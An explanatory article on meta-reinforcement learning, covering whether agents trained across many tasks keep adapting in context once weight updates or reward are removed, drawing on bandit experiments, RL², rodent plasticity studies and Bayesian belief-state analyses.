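# Whether meta-trained agents keep adapting after the training reward is removed

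## What is a meta-trained agent, and which reward can be removed from it?

A meta-trained agent is a computer program that has learned, by practising many related tasks, to improve at a new task while carrying it out. It practises through reinforcement learning, in which the program tries actions, receives a number (the *reward*) that scores the result, and is adjusted slightly to make high-scoring actions more likely. While ordinary reinforcement learning produces an agent that is good at the task it practised, meta-training aims to produce one that can try a few things on an unfamiliar task and settle on what works, without further training.

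Hoppmann and Scholz (2026), in *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, use a racing game to show how meta-training differs from ordinary training. An agent that has learned one track must often start from scratch when heavy rain makes the road slippery, although most of what it learned about steering and braking still applies. Meta-training instead runs the agent on many tracks that vary in slipperiness, so that it learns general driving skills and how to find out quickly how slippery the current track is. The set of tracks, together with the probability of drawing each one, is called a *task distribution*. Tasks in a distribution normally have the same possible actions and the same kind of observations, but differ in what earns reward or in how the environment responds to actions.

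The question of whether this ability lasts after the reward is removed has several meanings, because reward affects a meta-trained agent in two ways and an experimenter can remove either one.

### Weights, activations and memory

An agent's *policy* is the rule that assigns a probability to each available action based on what the agent has observed. A neural network computes the policy. The network's *weights* are the strengths of its connections; training sets them, and they stay the same from one input to the next. Its *activations* are the values it computes from a particular input, and they change at every step. According to *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Moeini, Wang and colleagues, 2025), choosing an action takes a forward pass, in which the input runs through the network. Changing the weights usually also takes a backward pass, which calculates how a small change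 in each weight would have altered the result and requires a lot of computation in a large network.

A network that receives only the present observation cannot change its behaviour with experience unless its weights change, so the agent needs a memory. A *recurrent network* feeds some of its activations back into itself at the next step, which gives it a running summary of what has happened. This summary can be small. *Learning to Reinforcement Learn* (Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2016), for example, used 48 memory units in its simpler experiments. A *transformer*, the design behind current language models, keeps the record itself rather than a summary, in a *context window* of limited length, and processes it at each step.

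*Imitation Dominates Reinforcement* (2026) describes a simple version of this for language models. After each attempt, a fixed template turns the model's actions and reward into text, which is added to the input for the next attempt. The weights never change. Run and Ding (2026), in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity*, add a condition so that the idea doesn't cover every prompt. The context must contain evidence that the model can use to change its later decisions in a way that suits the task.

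*In-context adaptation* is a change in an agent's behaviour that depends on what it has observed during its current task, while its weights stay fixed. The *inner learner* is whatever process inside the network produces this change. Researchers disagree about whether that process counts as learning, so the name is only a convenient label.

The definition excludes the well-known family of methods based on MAML (model-agnostic meta-learning). MAML trains a set of starting weights so that one or a few ordinary weight updates greatly improve performance on a new task. The adaptation consists of those updates, so freezing the weights ends it.

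### The two loops

Two 2016 papers, one by Wang and colleagues and the other, *RL²*, by Duan, Schulman and colleagues, proposed the method that most later work on memory-based agents builds on. *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Beck, Vuorio and colleagues, 2023) presents it as an algorithm, outlined below.

1. Draw a task at random from the task distribution.
2. Reset the agent's memory, so that nothing carries over from the task before.
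3. Let the agent act for an episode. At each step the network receives the current observation, its own previous action and the reward that followed; it updates its memory and chooses the next action.
4. Use the rewards from the episode, usually pooled over several tasks, to update the weights.
5. Go back to the first step with a new task.

The *outer loop* is the whole cycle, which changes the weights slowly across many tasks. The inner learner operates within step 3, where only the activations change.

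Here, "episode" means the whole time an agent spends on one task between two resets of its memory, which is how Wang and colleagues use the word. An episode may include several *attempts*. In a maze task that Duan and colleagues built, the agent starts the same maze more than once, with the target in the same place, and it can use what it found on the first attempt to go straight to the target on the next. Duan and colleagues call each attempt an episode and the whole series a trial, while Wang and colleagues use "trial" for a single choice.

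In symbols, the outer loop looks for weights $\theta$ that maximise

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{m\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^{t}r_t\right]\right],$$

where the agent chooses each action from its history:

$$a_t\sim\pi_\theta(\,\cdot\mid H_t),\qquad H_t=\big(\{(x_s,a_s,r_s)\}_{s<t},\;x_t\big).$$

Here $m$ is a task drawn from the distribution $\mathcal{D}$, $T$ is the number of steps in the episode, and $x_t$, $a_t$ and $r_t$ are the observation, action and reward at step $t$. The history $H_t$ contains all three for every earlier step $s$, in order, plus the current observation. The factor $\gamma$, at most 1, discounts later rewards. The outer average is over tasks, and the inner one is over chance events within a task, including the agent's random choices.

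The formula has no term for learning, but two of its features create pressure to adapt. The sum runs over the entire episode, so an action that earns little now can still raise the total if it reveals something useful for later. The action also depends on the whole history, including past rewards. Duan and colleagues conclude that as long as different tasks call for different strategies, an agent can only score well by acting on its current belief about which task it is in. When adaptation appears, it is because agents without it collect less reward, not because anyone programmed it in.

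### A two-armed bandit

The simplest example is a two-armed bandit, a slot machine with two arms that each pay 1 with some fixed probability and 0 otherwise. In Wang and colleagues' version, each episode began with two new probabilities, drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, which then held for 100 pulls. Training lasted 20,000 episodes. At each pull, the network received its last action, the last reward and the pull number.

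Always favoring the left arm doesn't help here, because over many episodes each arm is the better one half the time. A player who ignores the outcomes collects 50 on average in 100 pulls. A player who knew the better arm from the start would average about 67, since the larger of two random draws between 0 and 1 averages two thirds. In-context adaptation can therefore add at most about 17 to the average.

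Suppose the left arm has paid on three of four pulls and the right arm has failed on its only pull. If all payout probabilities were equally likely beforehand, the best estimate of an arm's chance of paying is (wins + 1) / (pulls + 2), which gives 4/6 for the left arm and 1/3 for the right. The order of the pulls doesn't matter, so four counts (wins and losses on each arm) contain all the information the history provides about the machine. This summary is called a *belief state*. A good player also considers how many pulls remain, because another test of the right arm may be worthwhile with 95 pulls left but not with one. Beck and colleagues note that a recurrent network receives all the information needed to compute the belief state, so training can in principle lead it to carry the equivalent of those counts in its activations.

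### The two routes of reward

Take one pull. The agent chooses left and the machine pays 1. That number now travels by two routes.

One way the reward affects the agent is by entering the network as part of the next input, along with the last action, "left". It changes the network's activations, which changes the probability of choosing left again. Reward that enters this way is called the *observed reward*, and its effect lasts at most until the next memory reset.

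The reward also goes to the program that trains the network, where it serves as the *training reward*. Wang and colleagues used a common method in which the network also estimates how much reward to expect. The program then makes an action more likely if the outcome beat the estimate and less likely if it fell short. The agent doesn't receive the reward as input by this route, but the effect of training stays in the weights and shapes behaviour on every later task.

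In ordinary meta-training the two are the same number, which makes them easy to confuse, but nothing forces them to agree. Stadie, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Some Considerations on Learning to Explore via Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, separated them on purpose. Their method, E-RL², divides the attempts at a task into exploratory and exploiting ones. During an exploratory attempt the network receives its rewards as usual. When the weight update comes, the training program sets those same rewards to zero, so that the total credited to the agent from step $i$ onward is

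$$R_i=\sum_{j=i}^{T}\gamma^{j}\,r_j\,\chi_j,$$

with $\chi_j=0$ for steps in an exploratory attempt and $\chi_j=1$ otherwise. Stadie and colleagues hoped that an agent under no pressure to score at once would spend its early attempts on finding out how the task works.

Reward can also be used in the weight update but left out of the agent's input. Beck and colleagues imagine a company that trains a robot chef in laboratory kitchens with expensive sensors that detect scratched counters, water damage and broken furniture. The training reward comes from these sensors. Customers' kitchens don't have them, so the designers may leave reward out of the robot's input from the beginning and let it adapt from its other observations. Some agents fall between the two cases, with frequent rewards in the weight update and rare ones in the input.

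Some agents that adapt in context never had a training reward in this sense. Moeini and colleagues describe a second way to train them, supervised pretraining, in which the network learns to predict the actions in recorded histories, such as the history of another algorithm as it learns. In the basic form, training updates the network to predict these actions more accurately, and the task's rewards appear only in the input.

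### Four ways to take reward away

With two routes, and with weight updates that can stop or go on, "removing the reward" covers at least four different experiments.

| Removal | Weight updates | Observed reward | What it would test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Updates stop | None | Still present | Whether the agent can adapt to a new task through its activations or context alone |
| 2. Observed reward hidden or altered | None | Blank or false | Whether adaptation needs the reward number, or can run on other observations |
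| 3. Empty training reward | Continue, with a zero, constant or random reward | Present or empty, depending on the design | Whether the ability to adapt survives further updates that no longer favour it |
| 4. No outside reward | None driven by outside reward | Absent for as long as the agent runs | Whether the agent can keep improving by a standard of its own |

The field's standard test is to stop the weight updates. This changes little for the agent, which still receives a reward after every action. Wang and colleagues ran the test by setting the learning rate, which scales each update, to zero and then giving the agent 300 new bandit problems.

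Hiding the observed reward removes information, and how much depends on the task. In the bandit, the agent has no other way to tell the two arms apart. On a wet racing track, an agent might adjust its driving from the car's skid alone, without seeing a score. Beck and colleagues explain that reward belongs in the input because the agent does not know the reward function of its new task and has to infer it. That reason does not apply when tasks differ only in how the surroundings respond. An agent that never had reward in its input, like the robot chef, also differs from one that learned to rely on reward and then loses it. Falsifying the reward is a separate test. The agent might follow the false number, or it might keep pursuing an internalised goal, meaning one that training has fixed in its weights.

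Continuing the updates with a random or zero reward differs from stopping them, because the weights can still change. A random reward changes them arbitrarily. Even with a reward of zero, the training program may have other terms to optimise; the one that Wang and colleagues used included a bonus for varied choices and a term for the accuracy of the reward estimate. This kind of removal also applies to an agent that has already learned to adapt. In what Beck and colleagues call unsupervised meta-RL, by contrast, the designers have no task rewards during meta-training and invent substitutes, such as a reward for behaviours that are easy to tell apart.

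In the last case, the agent loses reward through both routes and keeps running indefinitely. An agent that goes without reward for one episode may be able to rely on what it learned earlier, but one that runs indefinitely would need a substitute for the reward. Beck and colleagues describe methods that provide part of such a substitute by using an estimate of future reward, learned while reward was available, to guide adaptation after the reward is removed.

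### Why it matters for alignment

AI alignment is the work of getting AI systems to pursue what their developers intend. During training, developers can usually score an agent using sensors, human judges or known right answers that are unavailable after deployment. A deployed agent therefore usually gets no further reward, and what it learns and pursues depends on what training left inside it. If the inner learner stops working, the agent may fail in situations its training did not cover. If it keeps working, the agent continues to change its behaviour while nobody scores the result, so the aim of that adaptation matters a good deal.

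Researchers do not agree on how training reward bears on that aim. Alex Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) argues that agents trained by deep reinforcement learning will not come to value the reward signal primarily and for its own sake. In this view, reward for picking up litter strengthens whatever computations led to picking up litter, but this does not settle what the agent ends up pursuing. The writer Gwern has replied that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms, and the forum question *when is reward ever the optimization target* records the exchange. Meta-trained agents are hard to place in this dispute. In many ordinary systems, reward affects the network only through the weight update, but in meta-trained agents it is also an input, and training has favoured networks that use it.

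## Does adaptation continue when the weights stop changing?

Agents with a memory keep adapting after weight updates stop, provided the new task resembles the ones they trained on. Wang and colleagues trace this effect to earlier work in supervised learning, where a network receives the right answer after each attempt. In 2001 Hochreiter and colleagues trained a recurrent network on series of related problems, giving it the right answer to the previous question along with each new one. After enough training, such a network could improve at new problems without changing its weights. The two 2016 papers on recurrent agents replaced the right answers with rewards, which are weaker feedback because a reward only gives information about the choice the agent made.

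### Bandit problems with frozen weights

Wang and colleagues used an LSTM (long short-term memory), a recurrent network with gates that control what it stores and what it forgets. On the 300 new bandits that it played with frozen weights, they measured its *regret*, the expected reward that it gave up by pulling the worse arm:

$$R_T=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(\mu^{*}-\mu_{a_t}\right)$$

Here $\mu^{*}$ is the payout probability of the better arm, and $\mu_{a_t}$ is the payout probability of the arm the agent pulled at step $t$. If the arms pay with probabilities 0.75 and 0.25, each pull of the worse arm adds 0.5, even if that pull wins.

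The comparison was with three algorithms that people designed for bandits:

- Thompson sampling draws a plausible payout probability for each arm, given the results so far, and pulls the arm with the highest draw.
- UCB (upper confidence bound) adds a bonus to the estimate for arms it has tried less often.
- The Gittins index gives each arm a score that includes the value of learning more about it.

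The frozen network had less regret than Thompson sampling and UCB but more than the Gittins index. When Wang and colleagues removed the reward from its input, its performance fell to chance.

For these results, Wang and colleagues trained networks with 100 random settings of the learning rate and discount factor and reported the average of the best five. They chose the five using half of the test episodes and plotted results from the other half, so the scores are a fair measure of those networks. The results show that this kind of training can produce networks this good, but they are little evidence of how often it does so.

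*Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system* (Wang, Kurth-Nelson and Botvinick, 2018), a later paper by an overlapping group, plots each choice made by a network with frozen weights. The network tries both arms and then settles on the one that gives rewards more often. It takes longer to settle when the reward probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4 than when they are 0.75 and 0.25, which is sensible because closer probabilities take more pulls to tell apart.

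How the network responds to a result also depends on the machines it trained on. In one version of the task, the two arms' win probabilities always add up to 1, so a win on the left arm is also evidence against the right one. If the probabilities are 0.75 and 0.25, with either order equally likely, one win on the left makes it 75% likely that left is the better arm, and a second win raises that to 90%. With independent arms, wins on the left are not evidence about the right. The 2018 paper compares networks trained on the two kinds of machine, testing both on arms with win probabilities of 0.25 and 0.75. The network trained on linked arms found the better one faster. Standard Thompson sampling and UCB do not use this link because their designers did not build it in.

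### Where the frozen learner falls behind

Duan and colleagues tested longer and harder problems, and their results show where the method starts to underperform. They used a different recurrent network and training algorithm. They tested bandits with 5, 10 or 50 arms over 10, 100 or 500 pulls, and averaged the total reward over 1,000 bandits per setting.

They also built small random worlds with 10 states and 5 actions. The agent began each attempt in the same state and took 10 steps. The table compares the agent's average total reward in selected settings with that of the best hand-designed algorithm.

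| Setting | Random choice | Best designed algorithm | RL² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 arms, 10 pulls | 5.0 | 6.7 (UCB1) | 6.7 |
| 10 arms, 100 pulls | 49.9 | 82.8 (Gittins) | 83.5 |
| 50 arms, 100 pulls | 49.8 | 85.2 (Gittins) | 84.9 |
| 5 arms, 500 pulls | 249.8 | 406.7 (optimistic Thompson) | 401.6 |
| 50 arms, 500 pulls | 249.6 | 463.7 (Gittins) | 438.9 |
| Random world, 10 attempts | 100.1 | 150.2 (BEB) | 156.2 |
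| Random world, 50 attempts | 499.7 | 930.7 (OPSRL) | 936.1 |
| Random world, 75 attempts | 749.9 | 1449.2 (OPSRL) | 1428.8 |
| Random world, 100 attempts | 999.4 | 1973.9 (OPSRL) | 1913.7 |

BEB favours states and actions it has rarely visited. OPSRL extends an optimistic form of Thompson sampling from bandits to environments with several states.

The Gittins index is optimal for endless play in which later rewards count for less, but these games stop after a fixed number of pulls, so a trained network can beat it. Duan and colleagues also had to approximate the index. They point out that most published bandit algorithms aim for good long-run performance, which leaves some room to beat them in a short game.

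The network compares best with the designed algorithms when it has few attempts. A complete description of one random world takes 140 numbers, too many to estimate in ten attempts of ten steps each. Duan and colleagues think the network does well here because it settles on a decent plan sooner than the designed algorithms do. With 75 attempts or more it no longer leads, and at 100 it also trails several algorithms that it beat at 50.

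Among the bandit games, the network falls furthest behind the Gittins index in the one with 50 arms and 500 pulls. Even there it achieves about 88% of the index's advantage over random choice, so it is still adapting, but less well. To test whether a fixed network could keep track of so many arms for so long, Duan and colleagues trained the same kind of network to copy the index's choices, and it did as well as the index on new machines. A network of this design can therefore hold a good enough procedure in fixed weights, and the shortfall arose because the outer loop failed to find one.

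An agent can also come to depend on further weight updates if the outer loop makes them too often. In *Meta-reinforcement learning via orbitofrontal cortex*, Hattori, Hedrick and colleagues (2023) trained networks on a task in which the better of two options keeps switching, updating the weights only once per session of 500 choices. They explain that a network updated after every choice learns to follow the switches through weight updates, as an ordinary reinforcement learner would, whereas rare updates push it to use its activations instead. A network that relied on weight updates would lose its ability to adapt when training stopped.

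### A learned learning rate

If the inner learner were just a leftover of the outer loop, it should learn in the same way and at a similar pace. Wang and colleagues (2018) tested this with a bandit whose odds change during the episode. In a stable stretch of 100 choices, a given arm's probability of reward stays at 0.25 or 0.75. In a volatile stretch, it jumps between 0.2 and 0.8 every 25 choices. A good player should react strongly to recent results in the volatile stretch and treat a surprising result as chance in the stable one. Behrens and colleagues had earlier found that people adjust in this way.

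Wang and colleagues trained networks on 40,000 episodes with shifting volatility, froze the weights and ran 400 test episodes. To find out how fast a network was learning, they fitted a simple model to its choices, ten at a time:

$$V_{t+1}=V_t+\alpha\,(r_t-V_t)$$

Here $V_t$ is the estimated value of an option, $r_t$ is the reward, and $\alpha$ is the effective learning rate, the fraction of the difference between $r_t$ and $V_t$ that is added to the estimate. With $\alpha=0.2$, the estimate moves about 90% of the way to a new reward level in ten choices.

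The network's effective learning rate rose in volatile stretches and fell in stable ones, as it does in people. About 37% of the network's units tracked the volatility. The fitted rates were also orders of magnitude larger than the 0.00005 the outer loop used in training. At that rate, an estimate would cover around a tenth of a percent of the distance to the new odds in 25 choices, and by then the odds would have jumped again.

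The outer loop's rate scales a change in connection strengths, while $\alpha$ scales a change in an estimate, so their ratio has no exact meaning. The adjustment to volatility is better evidence. The outer loop's rate stayed the same throughout training, and the weights were not updated at test, so a learning rate that rises and falls within an episode must come from the activations.

The inner learner can also learn in a different way from the outer loop. The same paper uses a two-stage task in which the agent's first choice leads to one of two places, and the place determines the chance of reward. Action A leads to place 1 80% of the time and to place 2 otherwise, and action B does the reverse. Suppose the agent picks A, lands in place 2, and is rewarded. An algorithm that only strengthens rewarded actions will pick A again. An agent that has learned how the places are connected will switch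 to B, which leads to place 2 more often. The outer loop used an algorithm that strengthens rewarded actions, but the frozen network behaved as if it had learned how the places are connected.

### Changing the reward signal without changing the weights

Dopamine, a brain chemical, is thought to carry a *reward prediction error*, the difference between the reward an animal gets and the reward it expected. On the standard account, dopamine changes behaviour by strengthening or weakening connections between neurons, so it plays the role of the training reward. Wang and colleagues suggest that it also carries information about recent rewards to the prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain, so it would play the role of an observed reward too.

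"Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system" tested the idea on an experiment by Stopper and colleagues, in which rats chose between a lever that always gave a small reward and one that sometimes gave a large reward. When the researchers blocked dopamine as a lever gave a reward, the rats chose that lever less. When they triggered dopamine after the risky lever gave no reward, the rats chose it more. The usual explanation is that the false signal changed the connections between neurons in the rats' brains.

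The simulated version had a safe arm that always gave a reward of 1 and a risky arm that gave a reward of 4 with probability 0.125 or 0.5. The program contained two networks, a *critic* that estimated future reward and an *actor* that chose the arm. The critic received the true reward, and the actor received the prediction error. To imitate the blocking of dopamine after a risky win, Wang and colleagues subtracted 4 from the prediction error that the actor received. If the expected reward was 2, a win normally gave an error of +2. The subtraction changed this to −2, the same error as if the arm had given no reward.

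The simulated agent's preferences shifted much as the rats' had, although its weights stayed fixed. The manipulation changed the observed reward but not the training reward, since no training was taking place. The result shows that behaviour can change after a change in reward without any change in weights, but it does not prove that the rats' connections stayed the same. It also shows how closely this inner learner follows its input, even when the input is false.

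### Blocking plasticity in mice

Researchers can also test this division of labour in the brain, a system that nobody designed. *Synaptic plasticity*, the change in strength of connections between neurons, corresponds to the weight update, and the firing of the neurons corresponds to the activations. Hattori and colleagues interfered with each in the orbitofrontal cortex, a part of the prefrontal cortex just above the eyes.

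Thirsty mice chose between two spouts by licking left or right. On each trial, the program loaded water into the better spout with probability 0.6 or 0.525, and into the worse one with probability 0.1 or 0.175. The spouts swapped roles every 60 to 80 trials without any signal. Over weeks of practice, the mice got better at following the swaps. This slow improvement across sessions corresponds to the outer loop, and the quick adjustment after each swap corresponds to in-context adaptation.

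To block plasticity, Hattori and colleagues gave neurons in this region a protein that inhibits the enzyme CaMKII when blue light shines on it. Neurons need CaMKII to strengthen their connections in a lasting way. The block prevents new strengthening but leaves existing connections as they are, so it resembles setting the learning rate to zero. The researchers turned the light on for three seconds after every choice.

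In the first experiment, five mice had the block during all 30 training sessions, and five littermates received the same light without the inhibitor. The groups did equally well in the first five sessions. After that, the treated mice picked the better spout less often than their littermates, and their choices depended less on recent rewards. They still learned, but more slowly.

The differences in picking the better spout have P values below 0.0001 in both the middle and the late sessions, but those values may overstate the certainty. The paper describes its statistical model in two ways, and one of them has no term for the individual mouse, so it would treat many sessions from one animal as independent.

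The second experiment comes closer to the frozen-weights test. Hattori and colleagues trained another five mice without the block for at least 17 days, until their behaviour had been stable for a week. They then alternated ten days with the block and ten days without it. They found no detectable change in performance or in the use of past rewards, and the expert mice kept following the swaps while this form of plasticity was off.

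Silencing the neurons had the opposite result. Hattori and colleagues used light to shut down the region before the choice in about 13% of trials in six trained mice. On those trials, the influence of past rewards largely disappeared, and the mice fell back on a habitual preference for one side. Most of the influence returned on the following trials. Shutting off 30% of the units in the trained artificial networks also weakened the use of past rewards. The quick adjustments depend on ongoing activity in both the mice and the networks, and in the mice they did not measurably depend on new CaMKII-driven changes to connections in this region.

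The mouse result is weaker than the network result. Freezing a network stops every weight from changing, whereas this block stopped one form of plasticity in one region. Hattori and colleagues say they cannot rule out other forms, such as brief changes in how much transmitter a neuron releases, and other regions could go on learning as usual. With five expert mice, the experiment could easily have missed a small effect. The alternating days also gave the mice regular chances to repair any slow loss of skill, so the experiment provides little evidence of how well they would adapt after weeks without plasticity. Like the frozen networks, the mice had lost part of the updating process but kept the observed reward, which for them was water.

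Sun, Comrie and colleagues (2026) show in *Meta-learning is expressed through altered prefrontal cortical dynamics* what slow learning changes in a neighbouring part of the brain, the medial prefrontal cortex. They recorded neurons there in four rats over about 9,500 trials per animal, as the rats collected rewards in a maze with three patches. Each patch had two reward sites, and its supply ran down while a rat stayed and recovered once the rat moved to another patch. At first the rats relied on recent outcomes and stayed until the rewards ran out. Later they made short trips to a poorer patch and then returned to the best one, even when the poorer patch had just rewarded them.

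The neural activity changed at the same time. Early on, rewards and missing rewards moved it in opposite directions. Later, it moved towards leaving the patch whether or not the rat was rewarded. It also reset when a rat set off for a new patch, before the rat could know whether a reward was waiting there. Individual neurons encoded value about as strongly as before, so the change was in how the population's activity unfolded over time.

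This fits the idea that slow learning shapes a fast process that runs on neural activity. It also shows that the same reward can have a different effect once an animal has learned the rule behind it. But Sun and colleagues recorded normal learning, in which the rats' connections could change throughout, so their results cannot show whether the fast process would continue if plasticity stopped.

### Unfamiliar tasks and larger agents

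Most of the network tests drew new problems from the same distribution as the training problems. A new bandit machine, for example, has a combination of odds that the agent has never seen, but it is the same kind of machine. How well the agent adapts to problems outside that distribution depends on how they differ from the training problems.

Small changes to the task cause a frozen network little trouble. Wang and colleagues (2018) trained a network on a bandit task in which an arm becomes more likely to give a reward the longer the agent leaves it alone, but they left certain ranges of reward probabilities out of training. The frozen network handled those ranges at test too. They all lay between ranges it had trained on, so it only had to interpolate.

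The same paper includes a more demanding visual task, modeled on an experiment by the psychologist Harry Harlow in which monkeys had to work out which of two unfamiliar objects hid food. The simulated agent saw two pictures and received a reward of 1 for choosing one of them and −1 for choosing the other. The pictures swapped sides at random but kept their values for six rounds. Wang and colleagues tested the agent on 1,000 pictures it had never seen in training. The best networks had to guess in the first round but were nearly always right from the second round on, so the improvement can only have come from what they observed in the first round. However, they had already learned in training that the same picture is rewarded in all six rounds.

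Only 28% of the 50 trained networks reached this level, even after about 100,000 episodes on each of 32 parallel copies. This low success rate is again a weakness of the outer loop. The networks that did learn the rule could apply it with their weights frozen.

A change in the rule itself is more likely to disrupt adaptation. Wang and colleagues trained networks on bandits with two linked arms that gave rewards with probabilities of 0.25 and 0.75, then tested them on bandits whose probabilities were further apart or closer together. They also tried other combinations of training and test bandits, and concluded that the learned procedure generalises "to a certain extent" to related distributions.

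An agent that has trained only on machines with one good arm and one bad arm could fail to adapt to a machine on which left pays 0.75 and right pays 0.95. If it tries the left arm first, it is quite likely to win twice in a row. In training, two wins would have meant that left was almost certainly the good arm, so the agent stays with it and earns on average 0.2 less per pull than it could for the rest of the episode. Its inner learner still works, but it relies on the assumption that one arm is bad, which is false for this machine. With its weights frozen, the agent can drop that assumption only if training has also prepared it for machines that break the pattern.

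One response is to train on a much wider range of tasks, so that fewer situations are unfamiliar. The best-known agent trained this way is DeepMind's Adaptive Agent of 2023. Hoppmann and Scholz place it at the end of a line of increasingly complex memory-based agents that begins with RL². They credit its abilities in part to distillation, in which a new network learns from one that has already been trained, and an automated curriculum, which selects training tasks to suit the agent's current level. Both techniques improve the outer loop, which Duan and colleagues had identified as the source of the shortfall in their own much smaller agents.

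The frozen-weights test is harder to interpret for large models. Hoppmann and Scholz note that large general-purpose models increasingly show abilities that once required special training, and that the field rarely defines its performance measures precisely enough to tell whether such an ability is meta-learning. How much the agent improves between its first attempt and its later ones, while the weights stay fixed, is a better measure than a high score on an unfamiliar task, because an agent with very broad training may already have a suitable behaviour and use it from the first step. Harlow's task makes adaptation easy to identify because no agent can do better than chance in the first round, but few of the tasks that people would want a large agent to do have that property.

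## Is this adaptation learning, or a fixed policy reading its history?

A network with frozen weights applies the same rule at every step of an episode, but the agent's behaviour can change because the rule takes its growing history as input. Whether to call this learning is partly a matter of definition. In 2020 it also became a dispute about what meta-training produces inside a network, because a program that runs its own learning algorithm sounds more likely to have its own aims than one that looks up a response.

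### Why the best policy needs a history

In a *fully observed* decision problem, the current observation contains everything that matters for the next choice, so the agent needs no memory. In a *partially observed* problem, the agent cannot see something that matters and has to infer it from what it has observed so far. Meta-training problems are partially observed by design, because the agent cannot see which task it is in.

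A bandit machine looks the same whichever arm is better, so the best policy has to depend on past results. Training pushes the weights towards a function that maps the agent's history to good actions. Freezing the weights preserves that function, and the agent keeps adapting because each new result changes the function's input.

All the agent needs from the history is its belief state, which gives each possible task a probability. Let $b_t(m)$ be the probability that the current task is $m$, given everything the agent has observed before step $t$. In a bandit, where the reward is the only outcome, Bayes' rule updates this belief after each pull:

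$$b_{t+1}(m)=\frac{b_t(m)\,P(r_t\mid m,a_t)}{\sum_{m'}b_t(m')\,P(r_t\mid m',a_t)}$$

A task's probability rises if the task made the result likely and falls if it made the result unlikely. The agent's own choice of arm does not count as evidence about the task, because the agent chose without knowing which task it was in (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2019, *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*).

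### A bandit with two possible machines

In the bandit with linked arms, one arm wins with probability 0.75 and the other with probability 0.25, and either may be the better one. The belief is easiest to follow as odds. A win on the left is three times as likely if left is the better arm, so it triples the odds on left. The first win moves them from 1:1 to 3:1, and a second moves them to 9:1. If the first pull on the left loses, the odds become 1:3.

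A loss on the right arm triples the odds that left is better, and a win there divides them by three. The whole belief state therefore fits into a single number, a count $d$ that starts at 0, rises by 1 after a left win or a right loss, and falls by 1 after a left loss or a right win. The odds that left is better are $3^d$ to 1.

The best policy is to pull left when the count is positive and right when it is negative; at zero, both arms are equally good. Pulling either arm is equally informative, because a win on one is the same evidence as a loss on the other. The player can therefore always pull the arm that looks better, whereas in most bandits a good player sometimes has to try the less promising arm to learn more about it. The table shows six pulls under this rule, with ties going to the left.

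| Pull | Arm | Result | Count | Odds that left is better | Next choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | 0 | 1:1 | Left |
| 1 | Left | Win | +1 | 3:1 | Left |
| 2 | Left | Win | +2 | 9:1 | Left |
| 3 | Left | Loss | +1 | 3:1 | Left |
| 4 | Left | Loss | 0 | 1:1 | Left |
| 5 | Left | Loss | −1 | 1:3 | Right |
| 6 | Right | Win | −2 | 1:9 | Right |

The program only adds or subtracts 1 and checks the sign, in the same way on the first pull as on the hundredth. The agent keeps its choice after the loss on pull 3 but switches after the loss on pull 5. An onlooker would probably still say that it formed an opinion, put up with a couple of bad results and then changed its mind.

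The counting rule also gets better at the task. Averaged over many machines, it picks the better arm 50% of the time on the first pull, 75% on the second, 84% on the fourth and 95% on the tenth. Its expected reward per pull rises from 0.50 to about 0.73. In *Meta-Learned Models of Cognition*, Binz, Dasgupta and colleagues (2023) use a standard textbook definition, on which an algorithm learns if its performance at a task improves with experience. The counting rule meets this definition. They add that a network with random weights is, strictly speaking, not yet a learning algorithm, because more data does not improve its performance.

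So by this definition the agent learns, and it is also a fixed policy reading its history. The two descriptions are compatible.

### How training produces the rule without teaching it

Ortega and colleagues explain how the network can end up with the equivalent of Bayes' rule and the count without being given either. The training program draws a task, hides it from the network and generates results from it. Left is the better arm in nine out of ten training episodes that begin with two wins on the left. Averaged over those episodes, a third pull of the left arm therefore wins with probability 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.7, and a pull of the right arm wins with probability 0.3. A network trained to predict the next result after this history gets its best score by giving a left pull a 0.7 probability of winning, which is the Bayesian answer.

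The same holds for every other history, because when tasks are sampled and hidden from the agent, the episodes that share a history are divided among the tasks in the proportions given by Bayes' rule. Ortega and colleagues call the result *amortised* inference. The computation needed to find the right response to each history happens during training, and the trained network then produces that response in a single pass without updating its weights.

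An agent's policy includes both a belief about the task and a way of acting on it, and different training signals can teach different actions for the same belief. Ortega and colleagues describe one training method in which the network learns to copy an expert who knows the task. After two wins on the left, the expert would pull left in 90% of episodes with that history, so the network learns to pull left with probability 0.9, as Thompson sampling would. A network trained to collect reward should learn to pull left every time, even though it holds the same belief.

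The argument holds only if the memory starts each episode in the same state and is large enough to hold the belief, and if training finds the best solution. Binz and colleagues consider network size the lesser problem, because a sufficiently wide network can approximate any continuous function. They know of no theorem that guarantees training will find the optimum, although in practice it often comes close. The poor results of some frozen networks, such as those that fell behind on 50 arms and 500 pulls, show that training does not always come close.

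The difficulty of finding the optimum depends partly on how much the history can be compressed. Over 20 pulls, the two-machine bandit can produce 1,048,576 sequences of wins and losses but only 21 final values of the count. A network that learns to track the count therefore has far fewer cases to handle. Ortega and colleagues note that when no two histories are interchangeable, the number of cases grows exponentially with episode length.

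### Looking for the belief state inside a network

We cannot tell from good scores alone whether a network keeps a belief of this kind, so researchers have looked at its activations. Ortega and colleagues trained a small LSTM with 20 units to predict tosses of a coin whose bias changed from one episode to the next. An ideal predictor needs only the number of heads and the number of tails so far. If we draw each pair of counts as a point and each toss as an arrow to the next point, we get a lattice, because heads-then-tails and tails-then-heads lead to the same point. Ortega and colleagues projected the trained network's memory onto two dimensions and found a very similar lattice. This evidence comes from one network on a very simple task, and the comparison was made by eye.

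Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, made the comparison systematic. They used ten prediction tasks and four two-armed bandits, all simple enough for them to calculate the best possible behaviour. They trained ten networks per task, with episodes of 20 steps.

The trained networks behaved almost identically to the ideal agents. For the prediction tasks, Mikulik and colleagues gave both the same observations and measured how far their predicted probabilities differed. For the bandit tasks, they compared rewards, because several policies can be equally good. The ten networks behaved differently early in training, then converged on the same behaviour.

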